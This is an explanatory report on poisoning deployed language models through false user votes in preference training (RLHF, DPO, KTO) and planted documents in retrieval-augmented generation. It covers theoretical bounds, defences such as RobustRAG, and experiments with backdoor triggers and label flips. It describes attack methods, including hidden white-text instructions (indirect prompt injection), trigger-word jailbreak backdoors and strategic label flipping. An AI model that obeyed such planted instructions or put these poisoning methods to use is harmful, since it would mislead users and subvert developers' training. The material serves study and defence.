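# Poisoning of User Feedback and Retrieval Documents in Deployed Language Models

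## How user votes and outside documents enter a deployed language model

Poisoning a machine learning system means planting or altering data that the system learns from or looks up, so that it behaves as an attacker wants. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text and drawing from those probabilities. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine the probabilities, and most of it is finished before the public uses the model. After that, outsiders still supply material in two ways. Users vote on the answers they get, and a developer can turn the votes into training data. Many products also fetch documents that other people wrote and give them to the model along with the user's question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

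A software company might have a support assistant on its website. Each answer has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the company retrains the assistant on these votes every few months. The assistant also searches a help wiki that customers can edit. A customer who wants the assistant to claim falsely that the company refunds any purchase within a year could try voting on its answers or editing the wiki.

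### From a vote to the weights

The usual method for training on human judgments took its familiar form when *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described how OpenAI had built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The method has three steps.

The first is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample prompts, and training adjusts the model to make those answers more probable. It does this by lowering the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the answer someone wrote, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives that answer. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this.

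In the second step people compare answers that the model itself has written. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. Such records of which answer a person preferred, or of whether a person approved of a single answer, are preference data. The developer trains a second network on them, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score $r_\phi(x, y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's own weights. The link between scores and votes is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

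$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Equal scores give one half; a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

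Here $D$ is the collection of votes, $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ is the losing answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the collection. The formula has no term for who voted or why, so if someone swaps the winner and loser, the same calculation raises the score of the worse answer.

Honest raters often disagree, so a developer cannot treat every vote against the majority as sabotage. Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, even though they had passed a screening test and worked from written instructions.

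The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the weights toward answers that score well. PPO limits how far each update can move the model. The goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

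where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model from step one. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers that the new model writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Without that price the model would wander off to texts on which the reward model's scores mean little, or settle on one high-scoring answer for everything.

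In this report, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means the whole process of training a language model on votes through a reward model. For a false vote to influence the language model, it must first change the reward model's scores. During training, the language model must then happen to write the kind of answer the attacker wants, because PPO can only reinforce answers that the model produces.

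### Training on votes without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the middle network is dispensable. Their method, DPO, starts from a known fact about the PPO objective: for any reward $r$, the best possible model has the form

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

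with $Z(x)$ a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$, and put that into the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, both answers share the prompt, and $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself. Let $m_\theta$ stand for how far training has shifted the log-odds of the winner against the loser, compared with the frozen copy:

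$$m_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The loss is then an average over the recorded pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\, m_\theta)\big]$$

Each training step makes the response the voter preferred more probable and the other less probable. The further the model's current ranking of the pair is from the voter's, the larger the step, so a vote that matches the model's ranking hardly changes the model. This makes training on honest votes efficient. But once the model has learned from honest votes, a false vote very often contradicts its ranking and so changes the model a good deal.

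The formula for $\pi^*$ also shows how $\beta$ changes the effect of votes. Suppose four in five customers who compare the two refund answers prefer the false one. A reward that fits those votes exactly scores the false answer $\log 4 $ higher than the true one, and the optimal model multiplies the odds of giving the false answer rather than the true one by $4^{1/\beta}$. This factor is 4 at $\beta = 1$, 16 at $\beta = 0.5$, and about a million at $\beta = 0.1$. Real training stops short of this optimum, and one network has to fit many questions at once, so the example shows only the direction of the effect, not its size. A four-in-five majority is not hard to get, though, on a question where honest customers seldom vote.

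DPO needs pairs, and a support page with thumbs under a single answer does not supply them. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built a loss for exactly this kind of data, on the grounds that single approvals and disapprovals are cheaper, quicker to collect and more plentiful than comparisons. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists whose account of how people weigh gains and losses inspired it. With $f = +1$ for a thumbs-up and $f = -1$ for a thumbs-down, the loss is

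$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,f)\sim D}\Big[\lambda_y\Big(1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y)-z_0\,]\big)\Big)\Big], \qquad r_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The quantity $r_\theta$ measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence described earlier. In practice, the program estimates it roughly by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch and averaging their $r_\theta$. The loss decreases as $r_\theta$ rises relative to $z_0$ for an approved answer, or falls relative to it for a disapproved one. The weight $\lambda_y$ can be set separately for approvals and disapprovals, and both values are 1 by default.

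Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that KTO give more weight to whichever kind of vote is scarce. With one approval for every ten disapprovals, each approval would weigh 10 to 15 times as much as a disapproval, and a false thumbs-up would get the same multiplier. KTO also seems to offer some protection against false votes, but not at the start of training. As $r_\theta - z_0$ goes to either extreme, the example's effect on the model's parameters fades to nothing, so KTO in effect ignores votes that conflict strongly with everything else the model has learned, including mislabelled ones. When training starts, however, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so $r_\theta$ is zero for every answer and no vote has faded yet. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, report that false votes changed models under both KTO and DPO.

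Some current training uses no votes. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to one prompt, and a rule scores them, such as by checking whether a sum is correct. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, point out that an attacker then has no preference labels to poison, provided that the developer runs the training centrally. But no simple rule can check whether a support answer was helpful, so developers use thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to judge that.

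### From a document to an answer

RAG does not change the model's weights. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and their system illustrates the steps. They split the articles in a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A neural network, the encoder, turned each passage $z$ into a vector $\mathbf{d}(z)$, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. The vectors went into an index, which made the passages searchable. This store of passages is called the retrieval corpus.

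When a question $x$ comes in, a second encoder turns it into a vector $\mathbf{q}(x)$, and the retriever ranks the passages by the inner product of the two vectors:

$$\mathrm{score}(x,z) = \mathbf{d}(z)^{\top}\mathbf{q}(x)$$

One multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Many systems divide by the lengths of the vectors first, which gives the cosine similarity. The retriever keeps the $k$ passages with the highest scores; Lewis and colleagues trained with $k$ at 5 or 10. Their generator then combined the answers suggested by the different passages, weighted by score. The common practice now is plainer. In the notation of Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, slightly adapted, the program pastes the passages into the prompt and the output is

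$$R = \mathrm{LLM}\big(p_{\mathrm{sys}},\, x,\, \mathcal{E}_k(x, \mathcal{D})\big)$$

where $p_{\mathrm{sys}}$ is the developer's standing instruction, $\mathcal{D}$ the corpus and $\mathcal{E}_k(x,\mathcal{D})$ the $k$ retrieved passages. A poisoning attack replaces $\mathcal{D}$ with $\mathcal{D}\cup\mathcal{P}$, the same corpus plus some planted texts, and touches nothing else in the formula.

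A planted passage must rank among the top $k$ for the questions the attacker cares about, and once in the prompt it must sway the answer, often against honest passages that say otherwise. The score measures how similar the subjects are and doesn't account for truth or authorship unless the developer has added a separate check. If a customer of the software company adds a well-written help page about year-long refunds, the indexing job splits and encodes it like any other page, and the system may well retrieve it when the next person asks about refunds.

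*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path more finely into six stages: outside sources, indexing, retrieval, prompt assembly, generation, and delivery of the answer with any later repair. Attackers can intervene at several of these stages, for instance by tampering with the retriever. Planting text in the sources is easiest because it requires no access to the company's machines.

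### Who can write to each pipeline

The people who can influence the feedback and retrieval pipelines control different things, and much of the disagreement between studies comes from different assumptions about who controls what.

| Who | What they write | What they usually cannot set |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | Verdicts on answers, sometimes whole model answers | Which prompts they receive |
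| Ordinary users | Prompts and votes | The text of the answer they vote on |
| Data vendors | Prompts, answers and verdicts, ready-made | What else goes into the training mix |
| Wiki editors | Passages in the retrieval corpus | The users' questions and the ranking |
| Web publishers | Whole pages, including parts no visitor sees | Whether a search tool picks them up |
| Staff with access | Votes, training files or the index directly | Little, short of internal controls |

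In OpenAI's 2022 work, users supplied prompts, and about 40 contractors hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company ScaleAI judged the model's replies. OpenAI used at most 200 prompts from each user ID. With a thumbs button, the same user writes the prompt and judges the reply.

The customer still cannot control the reply. Most earlier research on poisoned preference data assumed an attacker who could write the prompt, both answers and the label, as a dishonest vendor or an intruder could. Hillel and colleagues studied a weaker attacker, called the ordinary-user attacker in this reference. This attacker can only prompt the assistant in a way that makes the desired falsehood a likely answer, wait until it appears, and approve it.

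For retrieval, Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can add text to the sources, as any Wikipedia editor can, but cannot change users' questions or inspect the language model's internals. Some attacks in their benchmark need the retriever's weights to compute which wording will rank highest, while others do not.

### Poisoned weights and poisoned documents

A false vote stays in a database and has no effect on the model until the next training run. The company may discard it before then. If the company trains on it, the vote changes the weights that every customer uses, including customers whose questions look nothing like the attacker's prompts.

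Removing the effect of false votes from a trained model is laborious. Deleting the votes does not change a model already trained on them, so the company must either go back to an older copy or retrain without the false votes, which requires knowing which ones were false. Further training on clean data may only suppress the behaviour the votes produced. Sanderson and colleagues planted a behaviour during supervised fine-tuning and found that clean preference training reduced it to nearly zero, but poisoned data in that later stage brought it back. They concluded that the clean training had switched the behaviour off without erasing it.

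A false wiki page can affect answers as soon as the indexing job has run, and can keep doing so for every user whose question retrieves it, but it doesn't affect answers to other questions. Once someone finds the page and removes it from the index, it stops influencing new answers, unless copies remain elsewhere. Lewis and colleagues counted this ability to inspect and revise knowledge among the advantages of keeping it outside the model's weights. Finding the page is harder than removing it. A company has to search the wiki unless it logs which passages went into each answer, in which case it can work backwards from a complaint. Xu and colleagues describe methods that automate such tracing.

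The customer can also combine the two routes by editing the wiki, asking about refunds, and clicking thumbs-up on the resulting false answer. If the company trains on that exchange, the model may keep repeating the claim after the wiki page is gone. Editing the wiki also gives the customer some influence over the text of the answer, which voting alone does not.

### False content, hidden instructions and pretraining text

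A planted document can give a model false information or instructions, and the two call for different defences. The page about year-long refunds contains only a false statement, and it succeeds if the model treats that statement as evidence. Another page might contain a sentence addressed to the assistant, perhaps in white letters on a white background, directing it to send anyone who asks for a refund to an outside telephone number. Hiding instructions in a document that a model later reads and may follow is called indirect prompt injection. A filter that looks for commands in retrieved text might catch the second page but would miss the first, which contains no command. Checking the facts against the company's refund policy would catch the first page but could miss the second. The categories overlap in practice, since a page with an injected instruction also has to rank well in retrieval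 before a model reads it.

Poisoning user votes or retrieved documents differs from poisoning pretraining text. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the web. An attacker can publish web pages in the hope that a crawler will collect them for a future model, though the wait may be long. Pretraining on these pages changes the model's weights, as training on poisoned votes does, but doesn't involve users approving or disapproving of responses. The same page could also reach a current model as a search result.

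### Goals and measures

The refund claim is an example of the most common goal in the literature, which is to make the system give a particular false answer to a particular question. Zhang and colleagues call this targeted poisoning and give the example of a system that names Tim Cook as head of OpenAI. A second goal is refusal, where the assistant says it does not know the answer even though the legitimate documents contain it. An attacker may also want to make the system's answers worse in general. The crude method is to swap the preferred and rejected responses at random in the preference data.

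Any of these can depend on a trigger, a word or phrase that switches the planted behaviour on. When the behaviour is stored in the model's weights, researchers call it a backdoor. The support assistant might behave normally except when a question names a competitor's product, and the company's ordinary tests would miss the problem unless they included that name. In retrieval, the trigger affects the ranking, so the planted passage scores highly for questions that contain the trigger and is not retrieved for others.

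The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, the fraction of test questions on which the system gives the attacker's result:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{the answer to } x \text{ is the attacker's result}\big]$$

$Q$ is the set of test questions, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Deciding whether the statement is true requires a judge. Sanderson and colleagues read the answers themselves, Zhang and colleagues used a language model, and Hillel and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in some experiments and a language model as judge in others. A model that picks a false option out of two may not state the same falsehood in free text. Xu and colleagues warn against ranking success rates together when the studies have different targets, budgets and assumptions.

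The size of an attack can also be stated in two ways, as the number of planted items (the poison count) or as their fraction of all items (the poison share). The share depends heavily on which items are included in the total. Sanderson and colleagues state theirs, for supervised fine-tuning, as a percentage of the 4,500 examples that teach refusal. Two percent of those is 90 examples, which is under 0.4 percent of the full set of 24,500. Hillel and colleagues poisoned a tenth of their 2,000 training examples, or 200. Against a million honest votes, the same 200 would be about 0.02 percent, and whether they would still work depends on whether count or share determines the outcome. Hillel and colleagues cite experiments on poisoned training corpora in which the count mattered more, though that result may not hold for other kinds of training.

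For retrieval, the poisoned share of the corpus is almost useless for predicting an attack's effect. Five planted passages in Lewis and colleagues' corpus of 21 million would be fewer than one in four million, but if the retriever keeps five passages and ranks those five first, they are the only passages the model receives. Studies of RAG therefore usually count planted texts per targeted question.

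## What can be proved about how much poison is enough

Suppose customers of the software company compare two answers about refunds, one true and one false, and no other votes enter the training. If $n_1$ votes prefer the true answer and $n_2$ the false one, the Bradley-Terry loss is $-n_1\log\sigma(\Delta)-n_2\log\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two rewards. The loss is lowest where $\sigma(\Delta)$ equals the true answer's share of the votes, which gives

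$$\hat\Delta = \log\frac{n_1}{n_2}$$

With 90 honest votes for the true answer and 10 for the false one, the gap is $\log 9$, or about 2.2. An attacker who adds votes for the false answer closes the gap with 80 and reverses it with 81. If only five customers had voted, all for the true answer, six false votes would reverse the gap. (Strictly, five votes to none gives an infinite gap, but real training keeps it finite by stopping early or penalising large weights.) An attacker who can alter votes already in the database needs only 41 changes in the first case and three in the second, because each change moves a vote from one side to the other.

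In both cases the attacker supplies roughly half the votes on that question, 81 of 181 or 6 of 11, however many votes the dataset holds on other subjects. Questions with few honest votes therefore take few poisoned votes to sway, and the attacker chooses the question. One vote beyond a tie also has more effect when the total is small. At $\beta = 0.1$, a six-to-five majority for the false answer multiplies the model's odds of giving it by about 6, while a 91-to-90 majority multiplies them by 1.1.

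A real model fits all questions with one set of weights, so votes about returning a damaged product can also change its answers about refunds. If a question has only five honest votes, honest votes on related questions may protect it, or an attacker may influence its answer by voting on those related questions. The figures 6 and 81 are therefore neither lower nor upper bounds for a real model, and the effect of the 100 poisoned votes that Hillel and colleagues tried has to be measured by experiment. To prove results about shared weights, theorists have to simplify the model.

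### Reversing labels in a fixed dataset

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study an attacker who can reverse labels in a preference dataset but cannot add any. The developer then trains on the dataset with DPO. The model is log-linear:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\psi(x,y)^\top\theta\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(\psi(x,y')^\top\theta\big)}$$

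Here $\psi(x,y)$ is a fixed vector of norm at most 1 that describes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, and training changes only $\theta$. The loss includes a penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2$, for moving away from the starting weights $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$. With this penalty the loss has a single minimum, and the analysis assumes that training finds it.

The proof relies on the fact that reversing a label changes the gradient of the loss, the vector that training drives to zero, by an amount that doesn't depend on the current weights. Let $\Delta\psi_i$ be the features of the preferred answer in comparison $i$ minus those of the rejected one. The honest label pulls the weights along $\Delta\psi_i$ with strength $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$, where $m_\theta$ is the shift in log-odds from the DPO loss. The reversed label pulls them the opposite way with strength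 $\beta\,\sigma(\beta m_\theta)$. Since $\sigma(t)+\sigma(-t)=1$, the two strengths add up to $\beta$, so reversing the label changes the gradient by $v_i=\beta\,\Delta\psi_i$.

Now let $\theta^\dagger$ be the weights the attacker wants, and $g^\dagger$ the gradient of the honest loss at that point. Training on the altered data ends at $\theta^\dagger$ exactly when the set $F$ of reversed labels satisfies

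$$\sum_{i\in F} v_i = -g^\dagger$$

The attack with the fewest reversals is the smallest such set. Each $v_i$ has length at most $2\beta$, so the attacker needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ reversals. $g^\dagger$ also depends on $\beta$, so a low $\beta$ does not necessarily protect a model.

Deciding whether any suitable set exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Yang and colleagues offer two partial methods. One looks for the fewest reversals by letting each label count any whole number of times. This turns the task into finding a nearby point in a lattice, or regular grid, for which fast approximate algorithms exist. A penalty on each reversal discourages solutions that use the same label twice. A large enough penalty provably rules these out, and a small enough one makes the best solution the true minimum, but no single penalty works for all datasets.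 These results apply to the exact optimum, but the fast algorithm's error can grow exponentially with the number of labels in the worst case.

The other method is greedy and works within a budget. It picks the label whose $v_i$ points most nearly along the gap still to be closed, subtracts that vector, and repeats. If an exact attack with $K^*$ reversals exists, the greedy method provably finds it when

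$$\mu < \frac{b}{(2K^*-1)\,B}$$

where $\mu$ is the largest cosine similarity between any two of the vectors, ignoring sign, and $b$ and $B$ are the lengths of the shortest and the longest. For ten reversals and vectors of equal length, $\mu$ must be below 1/19.

The same quantities give the defender a guarantee. No attack with $K$ reversals can bring the gradient at $\theta^\dagger$ within $\varepsilon$ of zero if

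$$\big(\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon\big)^2 > B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big)$$

With $B=1$, ten reversals and no tolerance for error, an attacker cannot reach a target if $\|g^\dagger\|$ exceeds 3.2 and the vectors are all perpendicular. If some of the vectors coincide, the threshold rises to 10. Near-duplicate comparisons help the attacker because their effects add up. The guarantee covers only one target at a time. Countless settings of the weights would produce the false refund claim a customer wants, and a defender would have to rule out all of them.

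The experiments are small. On random vectors in 200 dimensions with $\mu\approx 0.2$, the proof covers up to three reversals. The greedy method made no mistakes in that range and got worse only gradually beyond it. For real data, Yang and colleagues took 20,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and turned the text into features with DistilBERT, a small frozen language model. They tested the lattice method on 50 comparisons with seven labels to find, and the greedy method on 401 with ten. In a matched test on 50 comparisons, both methods found all seven labels, and the retrained model moved clearly away from the one trained on honest labels.

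These tests show that the methods can recover a planted solution, but not that they can corrupt a chatbot. Yang and colleagues chose the labels first and defined the target from them, so every target was reachable. The greedy method's guarantee covered at most two reversals on the real data, not ten. The log-linear model also did not generate text. For a neural network whose features change during training, the effect of reversing a label depends on the current weights, and cancelling the gradient at one point no longer ensures that training ends there. With a separate reward model, the change must also survive reinforcement learning. The attacker in this theory sees the features and edits other people's votes, which an intruder or a dishonest employee might be able to do but an ordinary user could not.

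### Adding comparisons to teach a chosen policy

A data vendor is better placed to add comparisons than to alter existing ones. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, ask how few additions will make a developer's training produce a chosen policy, meaning a chosen set of probabilities over answers. If $\bar D$ is the honest dataset, $D$ the added one and $\pi^\dagger$ the attacker's policy, the problem is

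$$\min_D |D| \quad\text{such that}\quad \big\|\pi^\dagger-\pi_{\bar D\cup D}\big\|_1\le\epsilon$$

where the norm adds up the differences in answer probabilities, weighting each prompt by how often it occurs. The attacker knows the honest data and the training method, and writes the prompts, both answers and the labels. For any desired difference in features, the attacker can also find a pair of answers that has it.

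Their attacks use many copies of one comparison between two answers. If the answers' features hardly differ, each copy pulls the weights only weakly toward the target. If the features differ a great deal, the target weights already rank the answers as the label does, so each copy again has little effect. At a margin of $t$ between the answers, a copy's useful contribution is $t/(1+e^t)$, which reaches its maximum, $\xi\approx 0.28$, when $t$ is about 1.28. The number of copies needed depends on the strength of the resistance to the target from the honest data and the penalty on large weights, divided by $\xi$.

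For RLHF with a linear reward model and single-turn questions, one of the resulting bounds on the smallest sufficient number is

$$\hat n_{\mathrm{RLHF}} \le \left\lceil \frac{\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2+2\bar n\,\|\omega^\dagger\|}{\xi}\right\rceil$$

Here $\bar n$ is the number of honest comparisons, $\omega^\dagger$ the reward weights that make $\pi^\dagger$ optimal, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. With 1,000 honest comparisons and both $\lambda$ and $\|\omega^\dagger\|$ equal to 1, about 7,200 added comparisons are enough, which is about seven times the honest data, though far fewer might also be enough.

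The corresponding bound for log-linear DPO, when the tolerance is negligible and apart from rounding, is $(\beta\bar n+\lambda)\,\|\theta^\dagger-\bar\theta\|\,(3\|\theta^\dagger\|+\|\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|)/\xi$, where $\bar\theta$ is the result of honest training. For DPO there is also a number below which no attack can succeed:

$$\hat n_{\mathrm{DPO}} \ge 2\left\lceil\frac{\lambda}{2\xi}\Big(\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\Big)^2\right\rceil-\bar n$$

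with $\epsilon'$ a tolerance on the weights. If $\lambda=1$, the target lies at a distance of 10 and the tolerance is again negligible, the first term is 360. Against 100 honest comparisons the attacker needs at least 260 more. Against 1,000 the bound is negative and rules nothing out.

The theorems don't establish that the number of additions an attacker needs grows in proportion to the honest dataset, although Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing that it does. More honest data raises the number of additions proved sufficient but lowers the number proved necessary, so a company can't infer from the theorems that collecting more votes makes it safer.

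Using the same lower bound, Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the target moves away from the starting model. The bound is above zero only when the target is far enough from that model. They consider this condition mild because attackers usually want something very different from the starting model, but with 100,000 honest comparisons and $\lambda=1$, the distance must exceed about 167. The standard DPO loss has no $\lambda$ penalty, and without it the bound never rises above zero. Developers can instead use training losses built to tolerate wrong labels, but Yang and colleagues note that research on these losses typically assumes random errors rather than ones chosen by an attacker.

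### Answering from each passage separately

In retrieval, a guarantee for the defender is possible even with a neural language model, because the developer controls how the program combines a handful of passages. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a system that gives each retrieved passage to the model in a separate call and then combines the answers. A planted passage with a hidden instruction can ruin the answer from its own call but can't affect the answers from the other calls.

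For multiple-choice questions, the answers are combined by majority vote. Suppose the support assistant retrieves five passages for a question about the refund period, and one is poisoned. If the four honest passages all lead the model to answer "30 days", the false answer loses 4 to 1. If only one of them mentions the period and the model answers "I don't know" for the other three, the vote is tied at 1 to 1. If two mention it, the correct answer wins 2 to 1.

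The general rule is to count the answers from the honest passages that remain after $k'$ poisoned passages have displaced the lowest-ranked ones. If the leading answer is ahead of the runner-up by more than $k'$ votes, it wins no matter what the poisoned passages contain. The proof covers attackers who know the model's weights, the user's question and the defence. Unlike a test, it doesn't depend on anyone having thought of the best attack.

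Free text needs more work because "30 days" and "within a month" are different strings. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts a keyword at most once per answer, and asks the model to write a final answer from the frequent keywords alone. If the threshold is two, a word that appears only in the answer from a single poisoned passage is always excluded. But if a word appears in one answer from a clean passage, the attacker can still raise its count to two. To certify a question, the program therefore tries every combination of such borderline words and records the worst final answer. If there are more than 15 borderline words, it counts the question as uncertified. A second version adds up the probabilities that the separate calls assign to each possible next word or word fragment. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so each poisoned passage has a limited effect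 on the total.

Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each question-answering dataset. Each question came with ten passages from Google Search, at most one of which was poisoned. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly without an attack and the percentage certified.

| Task and method | Mistral-7B: correct / certified | Llama-2-7B: correct / certified |
|---|---|---|
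| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, majority vote | 81 / 71 | 78 / 69 |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, keywords | 71 / 38 | 64 / 34 |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, probabilities | 62 / 37 | 61 / 31 |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 61 / 26 | 56 / 31 |
| Natural Questions, probabilities | 62 / 29 | 53 / 36 |

For 71 of the 100 multiple-choice questions, no text in the poisoned passage could have made Mistral's final answer wrong. The certified share drops by about half for short answers. An uncertified question may still withstand an attack. Under two actual attacks on the RealtimeQA short answers, Mistral with keywords still got 72 percent right. A short answer counts as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in the response, so a certified response could still contain a false statement next to it. Xiang and colleagues also certified scores for longer biographies, but they estimated some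 of those from a random sample of the possible responses, which isn't a proof.

What can be proved depends on the assumed limit on poisoned passages. Xiang and colleagues defend a small limit for web search, where an attacker would have trouble capturing most of the top results. That argument is much weaker for a wiki that customers can edit, since someone who can add one page can usually add five. When five of the ten passages are poisoned, the certified share falls to zero. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which combines the model's internal representations of small groups of passages, uses a similarly small limit. By default, it poisons one of eight retrieved texts (20 percent, rounded down).

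The method also works best on questions that a single passage can answer. If the refund period is on one page and the exception for business customers is on another, the model may miss the connection when it reads them in separate calls. Putting several passages in each call helps. Xiang and colleagues eliminated a seven-point loss of accuracy by using groups of three. But a poisoned passage then spoils its whole group, so fewer questions can be certified. The proof also requires the model to always choose the most probable next piece of text, whereas many products sample it at random.

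Certification requires a benchmark, because the calculation needs the correct answer and a set of passages known not to be poisoned. A company can use it to learn on what fraction of its test questions the assistant would withstand one poisoned passage. When a customer asks about refunds, the assistant has neither input, so it can't compute whether its answer is protected.

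## Experiments that alter preference data directly

A dishonest annotator, a data vendor or an intruder can alter preference records. Researchers simulate this by changing a small part of a public preference dataset, training a model on it, and comparing that model with one trained on the original data. The change is usually a label flip, which marks the rejected answer as the preferred one. To plant a backdoor, researchers also add a trigger to the prompt of each flipped pair, so that the model learns the reversed preference only for prompts containing the trigger.

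Several of these studies use the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022. Crowdworkers wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and marked the less harmful of two replies. This part has about 42,500 pairs of replies, so one percent is about 425 pairs.

### A trigger that had to pass through two models

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to create a trigger that would make a safety-trained model comply with any harmful request. They added one word to the end of randomly chosen prompts, flipped the preference labels for those prompts, and trained LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters using supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO.

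A small amount of poisoned data was enough to corrupt the reward model. Without poisoning, the 7-billion-parameter version scored the safer answer higher in 73 percent of test pairs, with or without the trigger. Flipping 212 pairs, half a percent of the data, lowered that figure to 42.5 percent with the trigger but left it at about 74 percent without it. A developer who tested only on ordinary prompts would therefore not have detected the poisoning.

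The language model was much harder to corrupt. At both model sizes, the trigger elicited harmful answers only once 5 percent of the pairs, about 2,100, were poisoned.

With 0.5 percent of the data poisoned, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 57.5 percent of triggered pairs. This is close to chance and gives PPO a weak signal, which partly explains why the trigger did not carry over to the language model. At 4 percent, the reward model favoured the harmful answer in about 70 percent of triggered pairs, but the trigger still did not carry over. The language model still had to write harmful answers itself before PPO could reinforce them. Rando and Tramèr used the same prompts for reward modelling and PPO, so a larger poison share also gave the language model more triggered prompts on which it might produce a harmful answer and earn a high score.

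A poisoning rate of 3 percent was enough when PPO made two passes over the data, though the attack worked less well than it did at 5 percent with a single pass. The lower rate was also enough when all the poisoned examples concerned murder, but the trigger then had little effect on other harmful topics.

The flipped pairs also went into supervised fine-tuning, where the harmful "winners" served as target answers. According to a footnote, the attack works without this step, but all the main experiments included it, and later results show that the difference matters.

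### Longer answers and favoured names

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make answers longer, which is less conspicuous than making them harmful but raises customers' bills, because providers charge by the token (a word fragment). Their method, RankPoison, chooses which labels to flip in a dataset of 330,000 comparisons. It starts with the pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred. A reward model trained on unpoisoned data then scores the answers for safety, and RankPoison drops the pairs with a large difference in score, since flipping them would visibly damage the safety training. Of the remaining pairs, it flips those with the greatest difference in length, up to 5 percent of the dataset.

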